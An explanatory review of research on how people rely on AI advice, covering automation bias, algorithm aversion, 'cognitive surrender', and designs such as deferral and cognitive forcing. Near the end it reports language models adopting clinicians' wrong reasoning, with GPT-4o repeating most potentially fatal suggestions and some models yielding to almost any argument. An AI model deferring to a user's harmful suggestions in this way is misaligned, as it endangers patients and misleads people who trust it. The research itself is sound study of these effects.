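In four of the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians usually kept their own wrong answers when the software was right. In other experiments, people have given up correct answers because a machine disagreed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called the first failure disuse (relying on a machine too little) and the second misuse (relying on it too much), according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. The same person can make both mistakes. Much depends on how sure she is of her own answer and whether she ever finds out that the machine was wrong.

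### Automation bias

Research on automation bias, which Mosier and Skitka wrote about in 1996, began with cockpit aids that warn pilots of faults and recommend what to do. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People overlook a problem because the system has not flagged it, or they act on a wrong recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both from settings such as aviation. A doctor using software that reads scans could miss a tumour it left unmarked, or order a biopsy of a scar it marked.

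One explanation for why people follow wrong advice is that checking it competes with other work for attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under a heavy mental load. The safety report adds that people may think the system is better than they are. Error counts alone cannot separate the two explanations, because the records would show the same error whether a doctor was too busy to check or checked and then deferred to the system.

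*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which found that wrong advice from decision software made a wrong clinical judgment 26 per cent more likely. The meta-analysis covered tasks such as reading heart traces and giving drugs. If 20 in every 100 judgments were wrong without the wrong advice, about 25 would be wrong with it.

### Aversion and appreciation

The best-known evidence for disuse comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which studied people choosing between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. People who had watched the algorithm perform were especially reluctant to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The paper attributes this to people losing confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in the person after the same mistake.

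Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite, which they called "algorithm appreciation", in experiments published in 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises eight of these experiments. When people estimated something about a picture (202 participants) or forecast romantic matches (286), they gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Other researchers had expected aversion to algorithms in the romantic forecasts. Most of the literature up to then had also pointed towards aversion, according to *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022).

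The two results are easier to reconcile given what people knew about the algorithm and what they were comparing it with. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites work in which appreciation declined as people learned more about how well the source of the advice had predicted. Appreciation also weakened in an experiment by Logg and her colleagues in which 403 people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another person's. A doctor could therefore prefer software to a colleague's opinion, but her own opinion to both.

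### Confidence, expertise and the kind of task

Self-confidence explains much of why people follow wrong advice and reject right advice. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) concludes from earlier studies that people accept or reject an algorithm's recommendations largely according to how confident they are in their own decisions. Lee and Moray's 1992 work with operators also suggested that people who trusted the automation more than themselves were more likely to go along with it.

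This is a sensible way to decide if people judge both themselves and the machine accurately. Judging themselves takes metacognition, which here means knowing when they are likely to be wrong. Suppose a doctor is right about 95 per cent of large shadows and 60 per cent of small ones, the software is right about 80 per cent of each, and the two sizes are equally common. She is right 77.5 per cent of the time if she decides everything herself, and 80 per cent of the time if she always follows the software. If she knows her weakness and follows the software only on small shadows, she is right 87.5 per cent of the time. A doctor who feels equally sure about every shadow cannot make that choice. *Knowing About Knowing* concluded that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately.

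Expertise makes people more confident, sometimes without good reason. Logg and her colleagues found that 70 national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than 301 laypeople did. The professionals heavily discounted all advice, so they were not prejudiced against algorithms in particular.

Experts also seem less prone to automation bias when the task resembles their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, though these counts are approximate because its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. All four studies that found no bias gave experts realistic tasks, and the studies that found it under the same conditions found only a weak effect. Much of the strong evidence came from online workers judging things they had no stake in,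 such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Some of the "automation bias" in experiments may therefore be people hurrying through a poorly paid task.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports that people are more averse to algorithms when a decision carries high risk. The paper also reports stronger aversion when a task is subjective or emotional, because people think an algorithm will ignore individual circumstances. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the findings on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that its effect may depend on the task.

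### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people who could consult a chatbot while they reasoned. They used the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that the answer replaces both intuition and deliberate thought. They contrasted this with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of the work to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest.

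In their first experiment, 359 participants answered seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Shaw and Nave gave 238 participants access to a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave the other 121 no AI. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short rationale. Participants opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

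Participants without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. Those with it got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident in their answers overall (77 per cent, against 65 per cent without it), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong. Many of those who followed it would probably have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

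The data also don't fully justify the word "surrender". Shaw and Nave counted people as surrendering whenever they adopted the chatbot's wrong answer, and as offloading whenever they rejected it and found the right one. By that count, across their three experiments, people surrendered in 73.2 per cent of the cases where they consulted a wrong chatbot. But this count would include people who worked through the chatbot's rationale and found it convincing, and the experiments did not record what people were thinking.

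In the second experiment, with 485 participants, some had only 30 seconds for each problem. The time limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, but it did not clearly change how people treated the advice they asked for. They followed wrong advice 72.3 per cent of the time with the limit and 74.6 per cent without it. A pooled analysis of all three experiments found more surrender under time pressure, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.044).

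The third experiment (450 participants) tested whether people would be more careful if given a reason. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often (92.2 per cent, against 87.6). They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, the experiment cannot show which helped. Even with both, people accepted wrong advice more often than they rejected it.

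Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants always had to give an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know,"* Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline, to see whether AI changes how readily they admit ignorance. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants each faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent a wrong answer.

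In the first experiment (314 participants), people without AI abstained on 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult the AI abstained on 6 per cent. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. The gap was wider this time, with people abstaining on 44 per cent of the questions without AI and 3 per cent with it.

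The other three experiments also varied whether participants could win or lose money based on their accuracy. In the paid condition, they gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for abstaining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
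| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5 per cent without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. The AI therefore did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge, and some people must have accepted a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right. In the fourth experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above the results in some search engines, and people abstained about as rarely as when they had to ask for it.

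Money made people abstain somewhat more in some comparisons, by similar amounts with and without AI. These results did not support the prediction by Marcoccia and colleagues that money would make people abstain more and that AI would weaken this effect. Money also made people consult the AI less often when they had the choice.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggested that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. The payment rule allows another explanation. If a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, people should answer whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so answering was sensible given what they believed. Their threshold may not have changed, and their error may have been believing the AI too much.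 People without AI were hardly cautious either, since they abstained on just 21 per cent of the questions despite rating their confidence at only 37.7. The researchers acknowledged that they could not yet distinguish trust in the AI from a lower threshold.

Under the experiment's rule and using the averages in the table, people with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without it.

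### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated a higher-stakes decision. Participants played the operator of a military drone. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants then saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, and every image carried a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot partner agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

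The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it could not process the images at all, and it disagreed in half the rounds regardless of who was right.

In the first experiment, with 135 students, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3 per cent. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. Decisions about whether to fire followed a similar pattern. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed themselves in 67.9 per cent of cases with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that displayed text.

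People who gave way had again been less confident at the start than those who did not. In the first experiment, those who changed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who stood by it. When the robot happened to agree, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, even though its agreement carried no information.

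The robot's disagreement in half the rounds was only weak evidence that it was unreliable, although Holbrook and colleagues remarked that people might have been expected to distrust such a partner. Suppose a participant is right 65 per cent of the time, believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. She should then expect to disagree with it in 41 per cent of the rounds, or about five of the 12, and it actually disagreed in six. She should also side with the robot whenever they differ, because by her estimate it would be right in about 68 per cent of those cases. Participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, at 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale. They never learned whether any answer was correct, so nothing in the task could correct this belief.

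People might resist the same robot if its advice were moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Holbrook's participants needed the robot only to recognise a symbol, a task people expect machines to do well. But the field study's evidence here is what people wrote about the advice, and people who say they distrust a machine may still be influenced by it.

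### What these experiments show about ordinary use

All three sets of experiments deliberately gave people much worse advice than they would normally get from a current AI system. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, Marcoccia and colleagues' model was nearly always wrong, and Holbrook's robot guessed. When advice is usually right, researchers cannot easily tell whether people are following it blindly or judging it sensibly, because both lead to the same answers. Bad advice makes the difference visible, and the experiments show that people often fail to notice errors and can become more confident while making them.

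Such experiments cannot show how often people are harmed in practice, because that depends on how often the advice is wrong. Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives a rough idea. If p is the share of problems on which the chatbot is right, and people go on using it in the same way, then

accuracy with the chatbot = 71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this gives about 51 per cent, better than the 45.8 per cent that people scored alone. The chatbot would have to be wrong on nearly two thirds of the problems before access to it lowered people's scores. If it were right on 90 per cent, people would score about 67 per cent, but someone who always consulted and followed it would score 90. In that case people would lose more by ignoring the chatbot or not consulting it than by following its wrong answers.

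The calculation assumes that people would treat a reliable chatbot as they treated an unreliable one, and they may not. People who use a reliable chatbot every day have reason to trust it more and may check it less. They would see fewer errors but might miss a larger share of them. Marcoccia and colleagues said that nobody had yet tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces abstaining by as much. They also tested three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right on most of the film questions but all failed on the hardest one.

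The participants may also have applied sensible habits in an unusual setting. A person whose chatbot has answered well for a year has some reason to believe what it says about a film. The experiments show that people don't notice when that reason no longer applies. Ordinary users can have the same problem when they move from questions an AI handles well to ones it handles badly, since the answers may look equally fluent.

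The settings were artificial in other ways too. Holbrook and colleagues said their task bore no resemblance to real military procedures, and they recommended testing soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. All three sets of experiments used single sessions, so they cannot show what people learn over months with one system.

### When following without checking is reasonable

Shaw and Nave accepted that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be the best choice. One can state the condition roughly. Checking is worth the trouble when

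(1 − p) × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the AI is right, d is the chance that a check would catch and correct an error, L is the cost of an uncorrected error and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose an AI is right about 98 per cent of film plots and 70 per cent of small visual details. A check takes one minute and catches half of the errors, and each uncorrected error wastes half an hour. Checking a plot saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 30 = 0.3 minutes on average, so it isn't worth the minute it takes. Checking a visual detail saves 4.5 minutes, so it is worthwhile. If an error wasted ten hours, both would be worth checking.

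By the same formula, it can be reasonable for a novice to defer. Someone who could not recognise an error has a d close to zero, so checking would waste her time and might even lead her to reject good advice, as the people who overruled a better AI about fake hotel reviews did. But she has to know roughly what p is for the question in front of her, and she cannot learn that from a general impression that the AI is good.

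A hospital may employ a doctor partly to catch the software's mistakes. On any one scan, she may be right to think that a careful second look is not worth her time. But if the software is right about 980 scans in 1,000 and she accepts all its answers, the hospital is paying for a review that catches none of the 20 errors.

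## Which ways of sharing a decision improve it?

A hospital that employs a doctor to catch its software's mistakes can choose when she sees the software's advice, what comes with it, and which scans she reviews. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that such choices can change. Discrimination is a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and response bias is their general readiness to accept advice whatever its quality.

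In the table, a doctor and her software disagree about 100 scans. Each scan either shows cancer or doesn't, so exactly one of them is right each time. The software is right on 60 scans and the doctor on 40.

| Doctor | Right advice accepted (of 60) | Wrong advice accepted (of 40) | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Readier to accept advice | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Better at judging advice | 45 | 10 | 75 |

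The doctor who accepts the software's advice more readily gets 5 more scans right only because the software is usually right when they disagree. If it were right on 40 of the 100, the same change would lead her to get 5 fewer right. Telling more accurately when the software is right helps in both cases, but few of the designs below make people much better at it.

### Who judges first

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, asked trainee teachers at a Chinese university to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation for each scenario, and the other saw the recommendation first. Six of the recommendations agreed with a panel of experts, and six contained a plausible error, such as assuming that a student was not engaged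 because they were silent.

When the recommendation was misleading, 53.5 per cent of answers were right in the group that judged first and 37.3 per cent in the other. When it was sound, 65.2 and 66.2 per cent were right, a difference that could easily be chance. At face value, these figures imply that judging first improves accuracy overall unless the AI is right more than about 94 per cent of the time. But the loss under sound advice is less well established than the gain under misleading advice. The experiment could not rule out a loss of about 12 points, which would lower that threshold to about 57 per cent.

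The drawback of answering before seeing the AI's estimate is that people rarely change an answer once they have committed to it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's estimates along with the image, and eight made a provisional diagnosis first. After seeing the estimates, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the radiologists who saw the flag from the start.

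On the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, seeing the AI first raised accuracy from 94 to 96 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it from 66 to 62 per cent when it was wrong. A change in response bias would produce this pattern. Overall accuracy, 91 per cent for one group and 90 for the other, is a poor measure here because only 7 per cent of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93 per cent.

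Radiologists who judged the images before seeing the AI's output took no longer than the other group, but they found the AI useful on 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. They also rated it much lower for speed. Reopening a finished diagnosis may feel like extra work even when it takes no extra time.

If the AI is better than the person, seeing its analysis first may mostly help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases to diagnose and a version of GPT-4 set up for the task. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent. Those who began without the AI scored 75 per cent, then 82 per cent after seeing its analysis. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on just the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis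 first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, not detectably more than the doctors who used it.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), sleep specialists marked brief arousals in sleep recordings, with the AI available either from the start or only as a later quality check. Their undercounting was about 24 percentage points lower when the AI came later, though many said they would rather have it from the start. To choose the timing, a hospital therefore needs to know how often the software is wrong and how serious its errors are, and can't rely on what its staff prefer.

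### Two independent judgments and a tiebreaker

The doctor does not need to see the AI's advice. In the hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger and colleagues compared with ordinary advice, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

The researchers reconstructed this procedure from ten existing data sets rather than running it live. They paired people who had judged the same cases without help, on tasks including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos and news headlines. The tree beat ordinary advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points.

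Having an independent tiebreaker settle disagreements between a person and the AI worked better than showing the person the AI's advice, because it used more of the AI's right answers. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people who saw its advice adopted it 34 per cent of the time, while tiebreakers sided with it 71 per cent of the time. Tiebreakers did worse when the AI was wrong, rejecting its answer in only 47 per cent of cases, whereas people who saw the advice kept their own right answer in 80 per cent. This is probably because the cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The AI disagreed and was right in 21 per cent of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13 per cent, so using a tiebreaker gained about 0.21 × 37 = 7.8 percentage points of accuracy and lost about 0.13 × 33 = 4.3.

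The comparison is slightly unfair, since the tree needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. Berger and colleagues did not test how well two people would do with the same extra labour if both had the AI's advice. The tree is also a weaker choice when people are bad at the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent, so the tiebreaker was close to guessing. The tree still beat ordinary advice there, but it did worse than three of the seven versions that added explanations. A hospital might do best to reserve its most experienced doctors for breaking ties, since they would then see only disputed cases.

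### Explanations

The large meta-analysis found that an AI's explanations had no clear effect on synergy, though designers have long hoped they would help people tell right advice from wrong. More detailed experiments suggest that explanations mostly make people more likely to agree with the AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations did not help people override wrong advice, but they raised how often people followed right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent.

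The effect also depends on the reader's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants without such experience who read a text explanation of a wrong suggestion switched to it 73.3 per cent of the time. Experienced participants switched 36.9 per cent of the time with text explanations and 59.0 per cent with bar charts. They were also slightly less likely to accept a right suggestion after answering wrongly themselves, so experience did not make people better judges of advice in general.

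Explanations sometimes change how people feel without changing what they decide. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people looked at the explanations and said they valued them, but they accepted the AI's recommendations no more often and were no more confident in their decisions. The researchers concluded that the explanations served as reassurance rather than as evidence to weigh.

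One reason is that an explanation usually comes from the same system as the answer, so a wrong answer can come with a justification as fluent as a right one. The doctor can catch the error only if the explanation contains something she can check herself. She can check "The shadow has grown since last year" against last year's image, but she can do little with "The texture is typical of cancer" except believe it or not.

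People who practised checking health claims with an AI that gave the evidence before its answer later did no better than people who were given the answer first, and possibly slightly worse. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports this result from a study of 552 American adults, some of whom practised from sources instead. About eight days after practice, those who returned judged 16 new claims without an AI's answer. The AI's answers during practice were always right, so the experiment did not test whether evidence helps people notice a wrong one.

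### Displayed confidence

In principle, a person can use an AI's confidence score to decide when to defer to it. A doctor who is right on 80 per cent of scans should follow the software when its confidence is 95 per cent and overrule it when its confidence is 60 per cent. This works only if the scores are accurate and she knows her own accuracy on the kind of scan in front of her. The scores must also be accurate for the scans on which she disagrees with the software, and even scores that are calibrated overall may not be.

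People may pay less attention to an AI's confidence score than to the label its designer attaches to it. The tool in *Who Goes First?* showed a percentage for every finding but raised a red flag only at 60 per cent or above. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20 per cent of the findings scored between 55 and 59 per cent, and 48 per cent of those scored between 60 and 65. A few points of confidence can't justify such a jump, so the flag probably caused most of it. The jump was smaller, from 25 to 40 per cent, among radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's output. A hospital that moves the threshold therefore changes its doctors' diagnoses, even if it doesn't intend to.

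*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) examines people's confidence in their own judgment. Its scenario analysis suggests that lowering the confidence of people who wrongly reject advice could improve a team's performance by 47.6 per cent, and raising the confidence of people who wrongly accept it could improve performance by 51.6 per cent. These figures assume perfect control over how confident people feel, which the researchers called unrealistic. A system would also have to know when a person was about to be wrong, and if it knew that, it could decide the case itself.

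### Making people think before they agree

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to reason before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requiring doctors to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

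Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on decisions made with an AI. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. One version of this also showed a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure, but the score made no significant difference.

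Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
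| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72 to about 67 per cent. At those rates, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than about one question in five. Forcing could still be worthwhile with an AI that is wrong less often if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a right one.

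Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and they did best on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted least. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought to get both the ingredient and the replacement right more often (11 per cent, up from 2), while for the others the rise from 3 to 6 per cent could be chance. But it was the people who enjoy demanding thought who trusted and liked forcing less than plain explanations. A hospital that introduced forcing might annoy the doctors it helps most, and help the rest rather little. Buçinca and colleagues suggested forcing people to think only in the few cases where it would probably change the result, which requires some way of predicting those cases.

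### Deferral

Deferral also depends on predictions about single cases, but it uses them to decide who makes the decision. The method has two parts: a classifier, which answers cases, and a rule that passes some of them to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows how to learn both from past cases. In outline, a hospital would proceed as follows:

1. Collect past scans with the true diagnosis, the software's answer and the doctor's own answer.
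2. Learn from these how likely the software is to be right on a scan with given features.
3. Learn how likely the doctor is to be right on the same scan.
4. Send each new scan to whichever of them has the higher chance.

Suppose a hospital has 100 scans. On 60 of them the software is right 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 80 per cent. On the other 40 the software is right 60 per cent of the time and the doctor 85 per cent.

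| Scans | Software alone, right | Doctor alone, right | Deferral sends them to | Deferral, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 48 | Software | 57 |
| 40 | 24 | 34 | Doctor | 34 |
| All 100 | 81 | 82 | | 91 |

Deferral gets 9 or 10 more scans right than either the doctor or the software alone, and nobody has to judge anyone else's advice. The gain comes entirely from the doctor being better on one group of scans and the software on the other. If either were better on both groups, the rule would send every scan to that one and there would be no gain.

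The example also shows why the most accurate software may not be the best partner. Suppose engineers retrain the software so that it is right 98 per cent of the time on the 60 scans but only 50 per cent on the 40. On its own it would get about 79 right, 2 fewer than before. With deferral the hospital would get about 93 right, because the doctor reads the 40 scans on which the software got worse. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie and colleagues, 2022) analyses the benefit of training a model to do well where the person is weak, instead of to minimise its average error.

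In practice, the hardest step is the third, estimating the doctor's chance of being right on a particular scan. She may have read only a few scans of each kind, and the true diagnosis may be known for fewer still. If the rule wrongly sends the doctor 10 of the 60 scans that should go to the software, and sends the software 10 of the 40 that should go to her, the hospital gets 87 right instead of 91. The doctor may also have information that the software lacks, such as what the patient has told her, and the rule can't take this into account when estimating whether she will be right. Charusaie and colleagues proposed choosing which past cases to have the person answer, so that fewer answers are needed.

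Even a good estimate of one doctor's reliability may not hold for another doctor, or for the same doctor later. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) points out that a rule trained on one person misassigns cases when someone else takes over, and proposes training it on a range of people. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) have the rule consider a person's recent performance, because fatigue or bias can change their reliability. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) has the rule learn while several experts of differing skill are at work. In one of its tests, which used pictures of everyday objects, the three "experts" were random draws from labels people had already given, so none could tire or adapt.

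A good classifier and a good rule for passing cases to the doctor are also hard to compute together. The aim is to make as few errors as possible, but the number of errors jumps whenever a case moves from the software to the doctor, so an algorithm has no smooth slope to follow. Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding such a pair is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem, even when the classifier and rule are both simple linear formulas and a perfect pair exists. Researchers therefore usually minimise a smooth substitute. The substitute in *Consistent Estimators* leads to the best pair given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but a hospital may have only a few thousand scans.

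Deferral also changes the doctor's work, which may make her less accurate. The hospital measured her accuracy while she read all kinds of scan, but after deferral she reads only the 40 on which the software is unreliable. She may tire faster, lose her sense of what a normal scan looks like, or start to expect disease everywhere. If her accuracy on those scans fell from 85 to 75 per cent, deferral would get 87 right. Her accuracy would have to fall to 62.5 per cent before deferral did no better than having her read every scan. Such changes can't be predicted from records made before deferral began, so trials that divide real screening cases are better evidence than simulations.

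### Advice on some cases only

A hospital that wants a doctor to decide every scan can use the same estimates to choose which scans the software advises her on. In the example, it would advise on the 60 scans and not on the other 40. Suppose its advice raises her accuracy on the 60 from 80 to 90 per cent. She then gets 54 of those right, plus 34 of the 40 she reads without advice, for a total of 88. If the software also advised on the 40 and its errors lowered her accuracy there to 80 per cent, the total would be 86. Selective advice gets 3 fewer scans right than deferral, but a doctor looks at every scan.

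An AI's silence on some decisions may also affect how people treat its advice on others. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants made six financial decisions in which the AI either gave advice or displayed "No advice available", then two more that measured how readily they accepted advice. A hospital would need to run a similar test with its own staff, because silence on some cases could make the advice on others look better chosen or make the software look less capable.

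### Discussion with an AI

Everett and colleagues designed their system to discuss cases with doctors as well as advise them. After the doctor and the AI had each analysed a case, the system listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited questions. An earlier study used the same cases with an ordinary version of GPT-4 and found no significant improvement in doctors' scores. Everett and colleagues credited the difference to the structure of the collaboration, which is plausible but rests on comparing two separate studies.

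The conversation itself may account for only part of the AI's effect on doctors' answers. Of the 43 doctors who judged first, 14 asked the AI nothing beyond what the procedure required, and all 14 still changed some of their answers after reading its analysis. Among these doctors, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12 after the exchange.

The doctor also influences the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 of the cases and found that when the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of her initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A doctor who took the AI's agreement as confirmation would often have been counting her own opinion twice. This is correlation neglect, and here the conversation created the overlap between the two opinions.

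Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's reasoning influences a model's answers. They simulated exchanges using 61 published medical cases and 21 versions of 8 language models. When the prompt included an expert's reasoning, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain came from copying, because the expert's list contained the right answer. When the prompt included the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the diagnosis, the models did worse by 5.4 points on average, though GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and one version of Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8 per cent of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters had judged potentially fatal.

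Several remedies are fairly simple. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy in the three models tested. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent. The simplest is to have the AI record its own answer before it sees the doctor's, and to show the doctor that version.

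Some designers want the AI to disagree on purpose. Turchi and colleagues included a provocateur, which challenges people's assumptions, among the roles an AI could play. An adviser's disagreement is some evidence that a doctor is wrong, but an AI that objects to everything can help her only through the content of its arguments. If she was right on 80 per cent of her scans, four out of five objections would be to correct answers, and she would need to be good at telling which objections were right to benefit from the fifth.

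A devil's advocate may help more by challenging the advice than by challenging the person. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI's recommendation and a language model that played devil's advocate. They found some evidence that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when the devil's advocate argued against it. This role needs a model that keeps its position when the reply is weak and changes it when the reply is strong. When Lopez and colleagues had simulated clinicians argue with language models over several turns, some models gave in to almost any argument and others rarely changed their positions. Bad arguments swayed even some of the otherwise firm models.

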